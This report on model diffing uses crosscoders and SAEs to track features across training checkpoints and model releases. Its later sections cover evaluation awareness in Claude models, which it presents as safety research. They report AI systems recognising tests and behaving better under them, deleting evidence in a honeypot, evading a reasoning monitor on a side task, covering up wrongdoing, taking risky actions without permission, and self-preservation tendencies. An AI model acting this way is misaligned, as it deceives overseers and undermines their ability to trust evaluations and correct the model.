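A diff of two versions shows how a model's features differ between them, but not how they changed along the way. If a feature for praise is twice as strong in this year's model as in last year's, the change may have come from a single update or gradually over ten. To tell which, a reviewer has to find the same feature in every version. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals during training, and a few publish them. A crosscoder can compare a whole series of snapshots because it can have a decoder for each one.

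### One decoder for each snapshot

Suppose there are 32 snapshots. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of all 32, converts them into one set of feature strengths, and rebuilds each snapshot's activations from those strengths:

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ¹ · h¹ + eⱼ² · h² + … + eⱼ³² · h³² + cⱼ)

ĥˢ = z₁d₁ˢ + z₂d₂ˢ + … + zₙdₙˢ + aˢ (for each snapshot s)

The loss is the two-model one with 32 reconstruction errors and 32 decoder lengths, so training shrinks a feature's decoder vector in any snapshot that makes no use of it. Put in order, the 32 lengths form a curve that traces the feature's history. Here are some invented lengths, scaled so that each feature's maximum is 1:

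| Feature | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | present from the start, then fades |
| B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | learned early and kept |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | learned late |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | temporary |

A two-model diff of the first and last snapshots would miss feature D altogether, and it would show B and C as equally new.

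All the snapshots share one feature strength, so a rising curve doesn't show whether a concept grew stronger or spread to new situations. Latent scaling has the same ambiguity.

A crosscoder can also compare models that are not snapshots of one training run. In their 2024 paper, Lindsey and colleagues trained one on three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each, so every feature had 30 decoder lengths. They then looked for a few patterns that could be combined to approximate every feature's list of lengths. When they used four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models, another the later layers, a third the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth the middle layers of the two larger models. The team took this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow, but called the analysis very preliminary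 and had not yet examined the features responsible.

### Thirty-two snapshots of Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public snapshots each. They chose 32 snapshots and trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Twenty of the snapshots come from the first 10,000 training steps and twelve from the remaining 133,000. Late in training, the snapshots are nearly 14,000 steps apart, so the crosscoders would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

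To check that decoder length measures something real, the team trained a simple classifier for each feature in each snapshot to predict, from that snapshot's activations alone, whether the feature was active. Longer decoder vectors went with lower classifier error, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports the decoder-length curves, although the team ran the check only on their smallest dictionary, which had 6,144 features.

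Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised model, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards, some gradually and some abruptly. Once formed, most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. Simpler features tended to form earlier. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4's complexity ratings of 100 random features correlated only moderately with the features' peak times (0.31).

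Ge and colleagues suggest that the model learns how often words and pairs of words occur in its first training steps. During that period, the training loss falls close to the lowest value that these frequencies alone would allow. Most features start to form only afterward.

Most features also changed direction around step 1,000, so that their decoder vectors before and after were nearly perpendicular. They kept rotating afterwards, but slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those just after the turn. Someone who looked in later snapshots for a feature's direction from before step 1,000 would have concluded that the feature had vanished. The crosscoder can still follow it because it identifies a feature by the text that activates it, not by its direction.

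### Connecting the curves to behaviour

A long decoder vector shows that a feature is present in a snapshot, but not that the model depends on it. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to simple tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The teachers near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the features that contributed most disrupted performance throughout training. Keeping only the top features usually preserved performance, but not on a harder task in which the model had to work out who received an object.

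In the agreement task, features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and three features were each the main contributor at different points in training. The same skill can thus depend on different features at different times. If dispositions work this way, a reviewer who tracked a single "flattery" feature could see it decline while the model flattered users as much as before.

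Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built a measure of this kind into their diff. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models of about a billion parameters each. They looked for moments when accuracy on grammar tests jumped or the middle layer's activations shifted, then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints around those moments rather than sampling the whole run. One Pythia triplet was the model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

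For each feature and snapshot, they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if the feature were switched off. The relative indirect effect is one snapshot's share of the total:

RelIEˢ = |IEˢ| / (|IE¹| + |IE²| + |IE³|)

If switching off a feature would reduce performance by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the three snapshots, its scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A Pythia feature for the word "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early, hardly at all in the middle, and again at the end. Comparing only the first and last snapshots would have shown almost no change. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps in one snapshot and does equal harm in another also looks unchanged. Bayazit and colleagues caution that they approximated the effects from gradients, which doesn't strictly guarantee that a feature causes the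 behaviour.

After 1 billion tokens, Pythia relied largely on features for particular words and word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, it had features for broader classes, such as plural nouns for groups of people. Accuracy levelled off at about that point, but grammatical features kept emerging and strengthening up to 286 billion tokens. OLMo's activations also kept shifting after its accuracy had mostly stopped improving. Features can therefore change while a test score stays flat, which is a reason to compare them across successive versions even when the model's behaviour seems stable.

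In BLOOM, several features merged during training. The snapshot at 6 billion tokens had a separate feature for the main verb in English, and few features other than punctuation ones spanned languages. Later snapshots had features that covered several languages, including one for "boss" that responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". The features that mattered most for agreement overlapped much more across languages written in Latin script at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. The overlap was smaller for Hindi and Arabic, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

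### What a longer series costs

Every feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each snapshot, so the size of a crosscoder grows in proportion to the series. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for the smaller Pythia model had 98,304 features, and each vector had 768 entries:

98,304 features × 768 entries × 2 vectors × 32 snapshots ≈ 4.8 billion parameters

That is about 30 times the size of the model it describes. Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 6 hours on one high-end GPU for two snapshots and 12 hours for three. They expect difficulties when comparing many snapshots of models above 7 billion parameters.

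Training a separate SAE for each snapshot doesn't save computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder over several layers takes as much computation as one SAE per layer with the same number of features, and the same reasoning applies to snapshots. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder reconstructed each snapshot's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that snapshot alone. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for dictionaries fitted to the weights that turn Pythia's activations into word scores. Dictionaries that spanned 32 checkpoints used many more parameters to keep one list of features, while separate SAEs needed far more active features. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on the early ones.

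A new release adds another problem, since an existing crosscoder has no encoder or decoder for it. The developer could retrain on the whole series, but that requires running every old version again and may produce a different list of features, as Jiralerspong and Bricken's repeated runs did. Freezing the existing features and fitting only new decoder vectors for the latest release would take less computation. Each feature would keep its identity, but a concept that first appears in the new release would have no feature unless the developer added one. For future work, Ge and colleagues suggest redesigning crosscoders to process snapshots as they arrive, and Bayazit and colleagues suggest computing each snapshot's contribution separately and combining the results step by step.

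### Is it still the same feature?

Anyone who trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint must then match features between them. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains an SAE at every checkpoint and layer, then pairs features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints to get the best overall correlation between their activations on a fixed set of texts. Matching errors add up over a long series. If each step matched 95 per cent of features correctly and errors were never undone, only about a fifth of the lineages would still be right after 31 steps. A one-to-one pairing also can't represent two features that merge, as BLOOM's did.

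A crosscoder removes the need to match features across checkpoints, but it can still break one concept into several features over training, which Ge and colleagues call temporal feature splitting. In their largest Pythia dictionary, they found three features that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed only for its own stretch of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. Smaller dictionaries divided the concept less. A search for features pointing in a similar direction found three in the dictionary with 6,144 features and eight in the one with 98,304. The team reports that temporal feature splitting is rare and mostly affects features that activate often. They suspect that the concept's activation pattern changed slightly during training, enough for the crosscoder to learn a new feature.

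This error is rare but important to a safety reviewer. When a tendency slowly broadens, its activation pattern shifts, and the crosscoder might show it as one feature ending and an unrelated one beginning. Larger dictionaries make this more likely, though they otherwise describe a model better. A reviewer could check for the error by comparing the directions of features that end and begin at about the same time.

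### Following models through post-training

Dispositions such as sycophancy form largely during fine-tuning. Several studies from 2026 examine model internals during this stage, but none appears to use a single crosscoder across a long series of checkpoints. They either apply crosscoders to two or three models or track many checkpoints with simpler methods.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two descendants of each of two Qwen models on identical data, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and one by reinforcement learning. To get comparable features, they trained one crosscoder on the base model and both descendants, then scored each feature by each model's share of the feature's total decoder length. A feature with lengths of 0.2 in the base model, 0.2 in the supervised model and 1.6 in the reinforcement-learning model has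 shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third in each.

They report that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, which settled early in training. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training and largely preserved the base model's representations. A small set of features was stronger in the reinforcement-learning model on problems that only it could solve. Disabling these features reduced that model's performance across tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model's performance. If reinforcement learning usually works this way, a reviewer would need a series of checkpoints more to follow its effects than to follow those of supervised fine-tuning.

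In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared only two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Using a dedicated feature crosscoder, they isolated a small set of features that control the model's tool use.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest published series of checkpoints from reinforcement learning. The team pooled activations from a small Qwen chat model and its checkpoints during training on mathematics problems, 13 in all in the main analysis, and trained one SAE on the mixture. Each feature has a single direction for all checkpoints, so the dictionary doesn't grow as checkpoints are added. Change appears as a rise or fall in the feature's average strength, called its drift.

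Only about ten features changed substantially. The change was smooth from one checkpoint to the next, though about 86 per cent of the total strengthening was complete within 50 training steps. It was larger in later layers, where the largest shift was more than four times that at layer 6. The strengthened features mostly concerned layout, such as the boundaries between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding them to the original model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent on a strict test that counted an answer only if the model wrapped it in the required format. The score after reinforcement learning was 17.5 per cent. The improvement was much smaller on a lenient test that ignored the format.

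Much of the early gain therefore came from answers the grader could read, not from better reasoning. This is a harmless example of a score rising faster than the ability it is meant to measure, and the features showed where the difference came from. Another 2,000 training steps did improve reasoning somewhat, raising the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

A fixed dictionary works only if feature directions stay stable across checkpoints. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some evidence that they do during reinforcement learning. It extracted directions for three concepts from a base model and two versions trained with reinforcement learning, one of which had the opportunity to cheat. The trained versions' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the base model's. The study then used a "shortcut" direction to score the model's attempts at programming problems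 throughout training. But three concepts are a small sample, and over a third of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had noticeably different directions in the base and chat models. In a shared SAE, such a change in direction would probably appear as one feature weakening and another strengthening.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks traits that are closer to dispositions. At each checkpoint, it averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measures how far they have moved from the starting point along seven trait directions. For comparison, it also tracks a frozen SAE with 256 features. The trait directions and the SAE come from the base model alone, so the monitor doesn't require access to the fine-tuning data. However, someone must choose the traits beforehand, and averaging would hide a trait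 that appears on only a few kinds of prompt.

Even a clean series of measurements doesn't identify the cause of a change. Each stage of post-training starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a shift during reinforcement learning may depend on earlier supervised fine-tuning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is a behavioural study that addresses this by training models along five paths, including two that apply the same stages in opposite orders. A crosscoder trained on the resulting models could separate the effects in the same way, but a developer would have to train the extra branches, because ordinary releases provide only one path.

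A model's behaviour can also change while the information inside it appears not to. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an open OLMo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent, while the performance of a classifier trained to read the same information from its activations showed no trend. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the information stayed constant. If it did, the change was in how later layers used the information, and a crosscoder trained on the layer the classifier read might not detect it.

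## Have AI developers compared internals across versions of their own models?

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models or models that researchers had deliberately altered. Developers can go further because they have snapshots of their own models and know what training came between them. Anthropic used this access in 2025 when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and it published the results in the model's system card, a report on how the developer tested the model. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the card as an example of model diffing that tracked evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises a test, over the course of training.

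The comparison used an SAE, not a crosscoder. Anthropic used a crosscoder to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model as a research exercise, and published the results months after releasing the model.

### Which features grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a diff between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked on the others by confirming that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable. They then ran both versions on the same text, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much the average had changed. OpenAI's researchers used a similar ranking to find the toxic persona feature, but in models they had deliberately made worse.

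Anthropic's team used eight sets of text. Four were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it emails it could use for blackmail. On these, features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that had grown most:

| Feature | Rank on synthetic honeypots | Rank on blackmail | Rank on research sabotage | Rank on financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
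| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | below 10 |
| Fictional content and entities | below 10 | 7 | below 10 | below 10 |
| Rationalism and AI safety | below 10 | 2 | below 10 | 9 |

The last feature responds to text about AI safety and to websites such as LessWrong, where people discuss similar scenarios. The synthetic honeypots give the cleanest evidence because the team measured activations on the prompts alone. On the other three sets, the team included the model's replies, so the features might have been responding to the model's own remarks that the scenario looked like a test. Those remarks had also become more common during training.

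The same lists contain many features with no obvious link to testing. The feature that grew most on the financial-crimes scenarios was for sexual roleplay, and others responded to fragments of words or to the colons in data files. Each list shows ten features from a dictionary that must hold more than a million, since one of the four highlighted features is numbered 1,016,802. People chose the four after reading the lists, as reviewers must with any ranking of this kind. The choice is reasonable because the features recur across separate sets of scenarios, but a reviewer who expected some other problem might have picked others.

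The features barely changed on control documents from pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but most of the growth was in features for the layout of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human". Features for factual explanation grew on a sycophancy test, which fits behavioural tests in which the model had become less likely to agree with whatever a user claimed. Two of the features that shrank most on the honeypots were for mystical, often harmful AI characters and for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic regards these changes as signs of a real improvement in alignment.

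The team also compared successive releases, using next-word scores instead of activations. They used Goodfire's amplification method to exaggerate the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model more often said that a honeypot was a test, and often said so earlier in its reply. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, and began some replies by offering a "reality check". Anthropic suggests that too much training against sycophancy could make a model rude.

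### Suppressing the features

The team then tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour. They selected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Four were the features from the diff, and six were other SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation. The remaining four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting sentences, for instance "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each direction while it worked through the honeypots.

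| Scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

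One synthetic honeypot tells the model that a compliance scan will soon uncover its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength also made the model mention tests less often, but by less, and it never misbehaved. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave.

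A second objection is that some of the directions may mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one also weakens the other. The team could not rule this out but considers it less likely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad conduct. The largest effects are also the maximum over 14 directions, and on the research-sabotage scenarios they amount to one or a few replies out of 50. The evidence that suppression can bring out some misconduct is therefore fairly good, but the exact rates are uncertain.

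Finally, the team tested whether the features predict behaviour when nobody intervenes. They used 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot because the final model remarked on the test in too many of the honeypots. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished misaligned replies from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain a small part of why the model behaves badly in some replies and not in others.

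### A stronger feature or a better disposition?

Evaluation awareness makes it hard to compare the dispositions of two versions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If an early snapshot recognises 40 per cent of the tests, its measured rate of misconduct is 6 per cent. If the final model recognises 90 per cent, the rate falls to 1 per cent. The tests would show a large improvement, although the model would behave the same in real use.

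Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about the card in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), writing that awareness of testing could account for much of the model's better safety record. He doubts this is the main explanation, because the model also improved on tests it couldn't have told apart from ordinary use.

In Anthropic's suppression experiments, the earlier snapshot misbehaved considerably more often than the final one when awareness was suppressed in both, and on the synthetic honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The snapshots therefore differ partly in disposition, not only in how well they spot a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did no worse under suppression than Claude Sonnet 4 did without it. If anything, this comparison favors the older model, since suppressing its awareness might have raised its rate of misbehavior too.

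This is a useful design for comparing versions. The team used the diff to find something that had changed and could distort the tests, then suppressed it in both snapshots before comparing their behaviour. The method depends on how well the suppression works, though, and later work on Claude Opus 4.6 found that suppression leaves much of the awareness in place.

Post-training probably made Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests more prominent without making the model better at recognising them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release, found that when asked directly, it was not especially good at recognising evaluations compared with earlier models. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could already recognise them near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent. This matches the earlier evidence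 that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features. A diff that listed only features exclusive to one version could have missed this change.

Anthropic also reports that none of the changed features related to deception or secrecy, and it found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. It calls the experiments "far from airtight". The ranking covers only a few sets of text, and its averages can hide a feature that is rarely active.

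### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, has a short section called "Unsupervised model diffing." The card also covers follow-up work on isolated cases in which the model deceived by omission, but there the researchers monitored features within one model instead of comparing two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several post-training checkpoints of the model. Researchers examined the SAE features that grew or shrank most and found no particularly concerning patterns. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy grew on tests of whether the model admits what it doesn't know. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims grew on tests of sycophancy, where users often make such claims. Features for AIs in science fiction shrank on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, so the model may have come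 to associate those scenarios less with fiction. That is nearly the reverse of what happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A stronger feature does not always mean a stronger disposition. For example, a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became significantly stronger across a broad range of test transcripts. Yet in Anthropic's automated audits, where another model probes the new one and scores the conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour, such as unprompted prayers or mantras, than Claude Opus 4.5. The feature measurement compares checkpoints of a single model, while the audits compare two releases. Even so, someone who had seen only the feature would probably have predicted more spiritual behaviour.

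The behavioural tests also showed changes that don't appear in the published diff. In one exercise, Anthropic instructed the models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 26 per cent of the time. The newer model also sometimes took risky actions in computer-use tasks without asking permission. The monitoring result concerns a capability, because the models were following instructions, but the risky actions are closer to a disposition. A diff between checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 would not necessarily show either change, because it may have come between the two releases.

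Other interpretability work in the card covers a single model. The team again used contrasting sentences to find directions for suppressing evaluation awareness. One direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, with smaller increases in deception of users and in self-preservation or power-seeking. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and deception in dedicated tests stayed near zero.

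The team then checked how well the suppression had worked with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Although steering had nearly stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from writing that it was in a test, the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of the blackmail transcripts. A suppressed model may therefore still behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too.

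The clearest link to proxy-seeking comes from an error in the training data. The correct answer to one geometry problem was 24, but the training process rewarded 48. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out 24 but wrote 48, and at one point said a demon had possessed it. The researchers traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Internals can therefore distinguish a rewarded answer from one the model reached by reasoning, although here the conflict was also plain in the text. A case where the model wrote 48 without complaint would be a much better test of what internals add.

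### Monitoring during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, has a longer section on internals. It covers monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, how post-training affected "transgressive" actions, and the model's unstated awareness of graders. It also examines two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, one of them after it had obtained the correct answer to a task it was supposed to solve.

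*Section 4b*, a set of public notes on the card, reports that an automated system periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and looked for SAE features associated with reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the features. Ken Huang's newsletter *Agentic AI* reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active during some of the model's misconduct even when its written reasoning gave no explicit sign of them. The worst incidents came from earlier snapshots.

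Monitoring of this kind tracks features that researchers choose in advance, so unlike a diff, it can't reveal a change that nobody thought to label. But it runs on the transcripts the model is learning from, so it could flag a single training episode in which a feature for concealment was active.

Evaluation awareness has kept growing, at least in what models write. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. If evaluation awareness keeps growing, each new behavioural comparison between versions will depend more heavily on the kind of correction Anthropic attempted for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

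### Other developers and release decisions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also compared their own models, but neither OpenAI's persona study nor Google DeepMind's work with diffing agents compared the internals of successive public releases.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. The model didn't reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This finding is about behaviour and doesn't show whether OpenAI also examined the model's internals. Comparing those internals with the earlier GPT-6 Astra's, or across the model's own snapshots, could have helped to establish when the tendency appeared and whether a later fix removed it or only hid it from the tests.

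Behaviour also led Anthropic to change its risk assessment recently. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after it disclosed incidents that occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the internals mainly affected how Anthropic interpreted its tests, leading it to warn that the tests might underestimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

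### Who can check the results

All the feature-level findings about Claude come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outsiders can't repeat them without the SAE and the weights of several snapshots, and Anthropic publishes neither. Its Fellows programme, which produced the comparison of Llama with Qwen, uses only open models in its interpretability research, according to Anthropic's post on that study. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about test recognition is a partial exception, because it is outside evidence that bears directly on Anthropic's interpretation, though the institute tested the model's answers rather than its activations.

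Journalists and commentators therefore have to work from Anthropic's account. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) reported that suppressing the features sometimes increased misconduct and that the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Both statements accurately summarize the card, but Transformer could not have tested either.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its finding of evaluation awareness, which weakens the evidence that its own product is safe. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card also includes the weak predictions and the full lists of top features, including noisy ones. But the Claude Opus 4.6 card shows only some of the "more notable and interpretable" features, without a ranking or a count of those the researchers read and set aside, so a reader can't tell how many looked worrying at first but turned out to be harmless. Neither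 card reports running the same ranking on a pair of snapshots with a known, planted change. Without that test, people outside the company don't know how large a change must be for the method to catch it, so the absence of deception features is hard to interpret.

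## Could these comparisons detect slow drift toward proxy-seeking or influence-seeking?

To test for slow drift directly, researchers could train a series of perhaps twenty models, each slightly more inclined to seek approval or influence than the last, and check whether a crosscoder or a rival method separated that trend from the other changes. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence so far comes from models in which researchers planted a trait all at once, studies that tracked mostly grammar and mathematics across training checkpoints, and developers' comparisons of a few snapshots.

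There are reasons to expect some success. Fine-tuning seems mostly to change how strongly a model uses features it already has. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Galichin and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. A slowly growing disposition should therefore appear as a gradual rise in features that a developer can label once and measure in every version. Internal measurements have also changed before behaviour did, as when the toxic persona feature rose in versions of GPT-4o trained on data with only 5 per cent bad advice.

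For a diff to catch the drift, four conditions have to hold together:

- The disposition changes the activations in the layer that reviewers compare.
- The text that they run through the models brings the disposition out.
- The change exceeds both the method's threshold and the ordinary variation between versions.
- Whoever reads the results recognises the feature for what it is.

Even if each condition held seven times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time.

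### Does the disposition show in the activations?

Kaplan came closest to a graded test. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked the models unrelated questions, including 30 about self-interest, each in six wordings. A reply to these counted as aligned only if the model declined resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed, so they measure something close to influence-seeking. He also used the code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to measure how far the models' activations had moved along a direction for power-seeking.

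One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table compares its fine-tuned versions with a version trained only on correct advice. The internal reading is a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version, and the other columns give the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking reading | Aligned answers, reasoning on | Aligned answers, reasoning off |
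|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 49% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | 71% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | 94% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With its reasoning on, the model trained on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful would have passed an ordinary safety test. Its activations, however, had already moved most of the way to those of the version trained only on harmful advice. This is good evidence that a disposition can show in a model's internals while its answers stay the same, but weaker evidence that only the internals could have revealed it, because switching off the reasoning also revealed it.

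Kaplan also took the internal readings on the prompt, before any reasoning. The readings therefore measure an inclination that the model may not act on in its normal configuration, but that would be exposed if an operator shortened or disabled the reasoning to save money.

The experiment differs from slow drift because each dose was a separate fine-tune of the same original model. It shows how the reading grows with the size of a change, but not how changes build up over successive releases. At the 7.5 per cent harmful dose, the power-seeking reading had not changed.

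### Does the test text bring it out?

An average score over mixed test questions can hide a change that affects only some of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested the fully harmful Qwen model on seven dimensions of alignment together. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Ranking features by their average change over mixed text can hide a narrow change in the same way.

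The kind of text matters as much as the mixture. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but, according to Kaplan's summary, the misalignment persisted when the model acted as an agent. Crosscoders are usually trained on equal parts web pages and chat conversations, so they would be unlikely to learn a feature for behaviour that appears only when a model is running commands or editing files.

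Developers could add agent transcripts to the text, including the model's reasoning. To compare many versions, they also need to keep the text fixed, because changing the text alone changes the features. But a fixed set becomes outdated. For example, a set assembled before a model could carry out day-long tasks would contain no transcripts of them.

### How much growth counts as a difference?

Suppose that a feature for seeking approval exists in every version of a model, and that its decoder vector becomes 5 per cent longer with each release. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* labels a feature as shared if its relative decoder norm lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and as exclusive to the later model from 0.9 upward. If the later vector is r times as long as the earlier one, and r is at least 1, the paper's formula reduces to

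Δ = 1 − 1/(2r)

A single release gives r = 1.05 and a score of about 0.52, which counts as shared. A reviewer who compares each version only with its predecessor gets 0.52 every time, however long the trend continues. Compared with a fixed first version, the scores rise as follows, with r equal to 1.05 multiplied by itself once for each release:

| Releases since the first version | Ratio of lengths, r | Minder and Dumas's score | Share of summed lengths | Label on Minder and Dumas's score |
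|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | shared |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 0.56 | none |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | none |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 | none |
| 33 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | exclusive to the later version |

Reaching the stricter cut-off of 0.95 on the share version would take 61 releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. At that rate, 20 releases would take four years and 33 would take more than six, by which time the feature would be five times its original strength.

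If reviewers rank features instead of applying a cut-off, the score of 0.52 only has to stand out from the rest. In *Delta-Crosscoder*'s version of the score, 5 per cent growth gives 0.488, just outside the range of 0.492 to 0.506 for identical copies. Harmless differences between real releases are therefore a bigger obstacle than the crosscoder's own noise, because thousands of features may grow or shrink by 5 per cent for reasons that don't matter.

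The example also favors the method by assuming that the crosscoder has one feature for approval-seeking, that the feature keeps its identity throughout, and that a stronger disposition means a longer decoder vector.

### Which version should serve as the reference?

Comparing later versions with a fixed early one lets small changes add up until they are large enough to measure, as in the earlier example of one-point steps. With 30 questions, Kaplan could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that started near the top of the scale. He would need about 300 questions to detect a single one-point step, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

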